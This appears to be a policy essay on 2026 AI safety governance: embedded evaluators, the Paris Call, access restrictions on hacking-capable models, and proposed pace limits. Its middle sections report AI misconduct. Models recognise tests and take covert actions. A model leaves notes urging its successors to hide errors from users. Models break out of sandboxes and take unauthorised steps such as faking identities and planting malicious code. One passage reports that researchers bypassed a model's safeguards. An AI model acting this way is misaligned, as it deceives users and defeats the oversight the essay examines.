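Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company may share architectural details when the need is strong enough. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic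 concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The specialist evaluator therefore has the weakest right to publish on the capability that triggered the Opus 4 safeguards, although METR could comment on the same risk.

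In September, Altman had also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

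The rules on conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator what to look for. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried employee may reasonably keep quiet under these rules. Three safety researchers said the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information with outside collaborators.

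OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company cannot withhold data from Apollo just because it is unflattering, but it can cite security, technical difficulty or intellectual property as a reason. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

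OpenAI therefore has no general veto over its assessors' conclusions, but it can keep some important findings from the public. The most serious restriction is the ban on discussing internal-only models, because companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Transluce can test at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released models. OpenAI's board committee will receive the complete version, which helps if the committee is willing to act on it. Kolter's testimony suggests that it sometimes is.

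Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sees a larger gap in that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They study how models behave, so they might show that a model had crossed a threshold, but not whether OpenAI then did what it had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company should not have the final say on what outsiders investigate. Mowshowitz is more favourable and considers the assessors well chosen and the work valuable, even though it falls short of Altman's pledge.

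The terms have improved quickly, which somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that this is only a first phase. In a pilot that ended in August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where staff accompanied them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose which parts OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Every assessor whose November terms are public can at least describe how restrictions affected its conclusions.

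Pressure from outside probably helped. According to a Reuters account in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, three weeks after Amodei had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control". Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable concern because the details that reveal how dangerous a model is can also reveal how to build it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible for a security flaw, since publication could help attackers, but less so for a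 finding that a model is too dangerous to release.

Both companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture may test that rule. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and its regulator can order it to change.

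### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Joining the talks did not commit anyone to signing. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the video meeting, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the six signatories.

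The signatories agree to outside testing "where appropriate", a phrase quoted by The Next Web. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Developers also commit to sharing warnings about serious incidents and having ways to shut a model down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

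The Paris Call is incomplete as an evaluation commitment. It names broad dangers and specifies who should receive the results, but it sets no common threshold. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide whether outsiders test a given model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already gone further in their own agreements with evaluators. The common format for results could still help outsiders compare companies that now report in different ways.

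| Company | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code (as of August 2025) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Not signed |

Google's absence from the Paris Call changes little in practice, because Google is bound by more detailed promises under the EU's Code. Meta's absence matters more, because Meta has refused the Code as well. It did sign the White House Accord, which is much looser than the Code.

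### How far the tests can be trusted

All these commitments depend on tests that show what a model would do in ordinary use. Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. This affects tests of behaviour most directly, since a model might behave well only when it detects a test. It could also affect tests of capability, if a model deliberately gave poor answers.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested several leading models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the improvement may be partly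 misleading, because models that get better at recognising tests may behave better in them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that later joint work found that awareness of evaluation and oversight changes how models behave. The same work found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user or OpenAI's leadership has asked for. A model trained this way has learned to look for signs of how it will be scored, and a safety test contains many such signs.

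An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of those models without flagging any safe ones. A model that passes then has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40%, and the chance after a pass rises to 6.3%. If all of them recognise it, the test catches none, and the chance after a pass is 10%, the same as before the test.

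Rare behaviour is difficult to find even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 trials. A popular model can receive many times that number of uses in a single day.

Evaluators have responded by relying less on staged tests. Apollo's project at OpenAI looks at how models behave both in tests and when OpenAI's staff use them for real work, and at what training rewards. Training records can reveal behaviour that an evaluator who saw only the finished model might miss. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

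Evaluators also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies gave it access to this reasoning in raw form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions. The method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, so Apollo is also checking whether reasoning about undermining safety controls would be detectable.

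A different approach is to study the model's internal activity. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This showed that recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour, and roughly by how much. Evaluators with access only to the public version cannot use this method, because they cannot alter the model itself.

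Greater access gives evaluators more material than they can read. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. They had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who depend on AI in this way also have to ask whether those agents are reliable.

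When tests are unreliable, it is important to decide in advance what an unclear result means. With Opus 4, Anthropic added protections because it could not rule out the danger. If a developer instead acted only once a test had proved the danger, a model that recognised the test could escape the limits altogether. But as tests become less reliable, a cautious developer can rule out fewer dangers and has to pay for protections more often, which gives it more reason to weaken its promise.

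## What does restricting access to a dangerous model achieve?

A developer that cannot rule out that a model is dangerous can still release it to people it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their best hacking models to selected users first, and the US government began to influence who those users were. Such limits give defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. They protect much less against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

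### Use, weights and chips

A developer can restrict the public's use of a capability while continuing to run the model. It can also keep the weights secret so that nobody else can run the model. Governments can go further and stop other states from obtaining models or the chips they would need to train their own.

| What the limit covers | Risks it can reduce | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a capability | Misuse by ordinary customers | Accidents inside the company, theft of the weights, users who get around the safeguards |
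| Possession of the weights | Removal of the safeguards by thieves or by people who download the model | Misuse through the developer's own service |
| Other states' access to models or chips | A rival's military use of the model, and its speed in training stronger ones | Misuse at home, theft, copying of a model's answers, chips that the rival makes itself |

The law and policy site Just Security points out that a foreign user might not need a model's weights to get code for a missile guidance system if the developer's public service can supply it.

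A developer can tighten the rules on its own service at any time, but it cannot recall weights that it has published. Amodei therefore argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to keep safe. Supporters of these models see it as a strength that no single company controls who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports David Sacks' further argument that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

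### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describe how the release works.

1. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable. Its classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and most biology research.
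2. An older model usually answers the blocked request instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, or Opus 5 for biology.
3. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse.
4. Security teams and life scientists can apply to a verification programme in their field for looser safeguards, including access to Mythos.

Large business customers can also use Mythos without verification through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This gives them the model's ability to find bugs, but only in a product designed for defence. Monitoring is temporarily incomplete because some customers may use Fable without data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers.

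Anthropic developed this arrangement in stages. In April it shared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only with selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their software. About nine weeks later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff and set the classifiers strictly enough to block many requests that were probably harmless. The classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

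Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. The drop means less inconvenience for customers, but it is much harder to measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

There is better evidence that restricted access helps defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox vulnerabilities. Software that one model has checked may therefore still have flaws that the next model can find, so defenders need a new head start with each generation.

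Limiting Mythos alone would achieve little. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which is publicly available, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic therefore also requires verification for advanced hacking help from Opus 5.5.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 companies

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved the companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI picked its preview partners, whereas Anthropic's verification programmes take applications.

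The limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the small and cheap Luna. OpenAI judged that even Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models further, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions no flaw that the 13-day delay helped fix. OpenAI had objected to making such previews the norm, because they keep useful tools from defenders and other users. But in September it chose a narrower limit for its next model, Astra, which had reached the critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release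 Astra broadly but to give the strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted testers at first.

### The government withdraws two models

OpenAI agreed to the June preview just after seeing what the government could do to a developer. The events began on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

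The order calls this framework voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so the framework would not cover a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

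The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the capability was not unusual. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official defended the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

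The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

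### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. The centre leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

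No law requires a licence for every new model, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress. Even the export controls had an uncertain legal basis, because it is debatable whether using a model on an American company's servers counts as an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) raises this question.

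In practice the critics have the stronger case. Anthropic got its models back on conditions, and the government can withdraw them again if the company doesn't meet those conditions, which is roughly how a licence works. Any developer that now refuses a "voluntary" review has to consider that it might receive the same order.

Developers also cannot read the rules in advance. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that this leaves it unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. A secret threshold may stop developers from tuning a model to score just below it, but secrecy about who gets access, and why, makes favouritism harder to detect.

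Anthropic does not oppose government power over model releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing and for government authority to block models that pose unacceptable risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He wants Congress to set the terms, with protection against political favouritism.

### How soon do others catch up?

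One of the models that matched Fable's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an American order to Anthropic could not affect. Critics of access limits argue more generally that if open-weight models catch up within months, restricting the leading model soon stops mattering.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's overall lag behind the United States is a rough guide to how long open-weight models will take to match a restricted American one. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cited expert estimates that put the lag at 7 to 10 months after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. On that estimate, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. The lag may be shorter now, because the American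 lead was narrow by March 2026. It may also be different for hacking ability than for AI capabilities overall.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that attackers could exploit, and defenders with early access repair 20% of the remaining ones each month. Attackers would have all 1,000 to choose from if they got the model on the first day, 512 if they got it after 3 months, 210 after 7 and 107 after 10. Most of the benefit depends on defenders making the repairs, so giving the model to too few of them wastes the head start.

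The same delay gives less protection against pathogens. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, and defenders cannot prepare vaccines for every disease that a model might help someone create. A head start of a few months therefore mainly postpones the risk.

How far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones also depends on access. Just Security reports that in February 2026, three leading American developers disclosed that others had been copying their models' answers on an industrial scale. Developers can train a competing model on such answers. Restricting who may use a model and monitoring for bulk copying could therefore delay the open-weight models that could later make the restriction pointless.

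### Denying chips to other states

Export controls on chips restrict access earlier, before anyone has trained a model. They exclude a state from the most efficient route to advanced AI and can preserve or extend the leader's advantage, as IAPS expects them to do for the United States. They also deny a country the chips for every purpose, including medicine as well as weapons research.

The United States has changed its policy on how widely to apply access restrictions. The Biden administration drew up a rule that sorted countries into tiers, and the Trump administration promised to replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists possible replacements, including stricter licensing worldwide and new controls on places where smugglers operate.

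Denying a state access to chips makes stealing models more attractive. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a rival could steal a finished model instead of spending nearly $1 billion on a training run with hardware it cannot easily buy. The most valuable targets are models companies have not yet released. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it. A government that restricts chips therefore also has to make sure its companies guard their model weights.

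A state excluded in this way has made no commitment to restrain its own developers, and it has a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The MIRI draft handles this better, because a state can regain access to chips by joining the treaty and accepting its limits.

### Who decides who is trusted?

Selective access also divides companies and countries into those with access and those without. Developers have mostly set the terms case by case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the issue is moving from open politics into national security, where outsiders have less say. Some European lawmakers called the June shutdown an American "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure AI of its own.

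Restrictions can also divide access within a single country. The Center for American Progress suggests that, because the rules are secret, a president could declare one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

Restricting access also shuts out many defenders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues for giving the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also get them. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports the opposing worry that equal access could help attackers first, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and a small hospital may take months to install a patch. A short restricted period followed by wide release, as with Fable 5, partly addresses both concerns.

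Published criteria, a right of appeal and an end date would make the choice of partners fairer, but the chosen partners would still gain an advantage. Foreign governments would also still depend on American decisions, which gives them a reason to support open-weight models even if they accept that those models are risky.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Developers' own staff still have access to a withheld model and may use it heavily. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company used both models heavily for coding and other work and had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

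Keeping a model inside the company that developed it protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model's own behaviour. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions.

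Newer models behave better in some tests. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be completed by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in real work.

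On 24 November Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for rewards and get around safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some of the more than two dozen sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

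A middle option, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer the models only for selected business, scientific and mathematical uses. The public can benefit from some results without using the model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can study the proof without access to the model.

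An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The company said it might slow down or hold back releases even if that hurt its own interests, and it had already delayed the initial training of one model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks when the danger is modest. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the first Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic had been using it internally since 24 February. The case for release is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, but restricting such a model to internal use also provides much less protection.

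An internal-only policy would also weaken government review. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, calls undisclosed models an important loophole. Under the June order, a developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered, but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release, so it never begins if the developer never plans to release the model.

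## Can an agreement slow development without stopping it?

Access limits do little to slow the work inside a company, where the newest models increasingly help to build their successors. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's view that AI's own part in the research probably explains most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

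A pace limit applies to development itself. Governments or companies could cap the computing power used in training, require a wait between models, set a ceiling on measured capability, or ban only AI research that runs without people. All of these limits leave developers some ways to build stronger models, and how much they slow AI depends on how far developers can get with those methods.

### Why a fixed compute cap loosens

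Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", which is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. A cap limits only the number of calculations. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a developer that always trains at the cap has *g*ᵗ times as much effective compute after *t* years. If *g* = 3, effective compute grows ninefold in two years, and the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to keep it constant.

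A fixed cap on training compute still slows development. Suppose that without the cap, training compute would grow fourfold each year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. Under the cap, only efficiency improves, so the same growth takes about four and a half years.

The threefold rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures how quickly the price of a given test score has fallen for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to it. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* gives a later, higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include improvements in the later stages of training,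 but it is a judgement based on patchy data, not a direct measurement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years at a fixed cap | Yearly cut in the cap that would hold it still | Time under the cap to match two years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI's low end) | 4× | 50% | 6 years |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 9× | 67% | 4.5 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100× | 90% | 3.2 years |
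| 50× (Epoch AI's high end) | 2,500× | 98% | 2.7 years |

The last column again assumes that compute would grow fourfold without a cap. At Epoch AI's best guess, two years of progress would take a little over three years with a fixed cap, a much smaller delay than the threefold rate implies.

An even higher estimate of algorithmic progress matters if the cap is meant to keep everyone away from a known danger. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed for a given level halves about every two months. The result depends partly on weights set by judgement. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 100 times the compute that a cap allows. It would come within the cap in 4.2 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, in two years at tenfold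 and in less than 14 months at sixtyfold.

A cap might also slow gains in efficiency, because some methods work better in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers would lose further gains of this kind if training runs stopped growing, but they could still improve their data, which Epoch AI thinks also explains much of the past progress. They could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early language model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A cap would therefore need a rule about training on the answers of models already above it, as well as a schedule for lowering it.

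Compute thresholds already miss some powerful models. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider measures to pace frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares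 the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it is meant to keep a self-sustaining process from accelerating out of control.

A mandatory wait between models would interfere little with slow progress and a great deal with a runaway process. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each model and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 90-day wait would make each cycle 50% longer. If automation cut the build time to 30 days, the same wait would make each cycle four times as long. However fast the research became, the developer could complete only about four rounds of self-improvement a year.

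In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one round. If a wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, a developer could avoid it by making many small improvements, unless the law compares each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. It exempts safety work but applies to any new model that advances the frontier. The company also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January and says it will wait longer if its safety and security are not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

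Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, describing it as a business risk. METR's team inside Anthropic could probably check the dates. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder, because a better way to monitor or train a model can also make the model more useful.

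Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in a quote published by Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but not about how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks rules for frontier labs would let the largest companies write the terms and shut others out. A waiting period seems unlikely to do that, since it delays the leaders and gives smaller companies time to catch up. But an agency that can extend one company's wait could use that power to punish it, and the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes that fear reasonable.

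Others think the plan asks for too little. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. To oppose such a pause, Amodei would have to rely on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

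### A ceiling on measured capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even an AI with exactly the right values could slip out of human control if people no longer understood it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

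They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

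loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Better predictions lower the loss, so limiting capability means setting a minimum loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a given level of loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about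 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

Unlike a compute cap, this kind of ceiling accounts for better methods and data. When they improve a model's predictions, its loss falls, so the developer reaches the limit sooner. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, speaking personally, considered perplexity much better than compute alone.

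But loss captures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training rewards a model for doing tasks well. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made it central to his reply on 4 December. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 gives them:

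| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's published figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that period.

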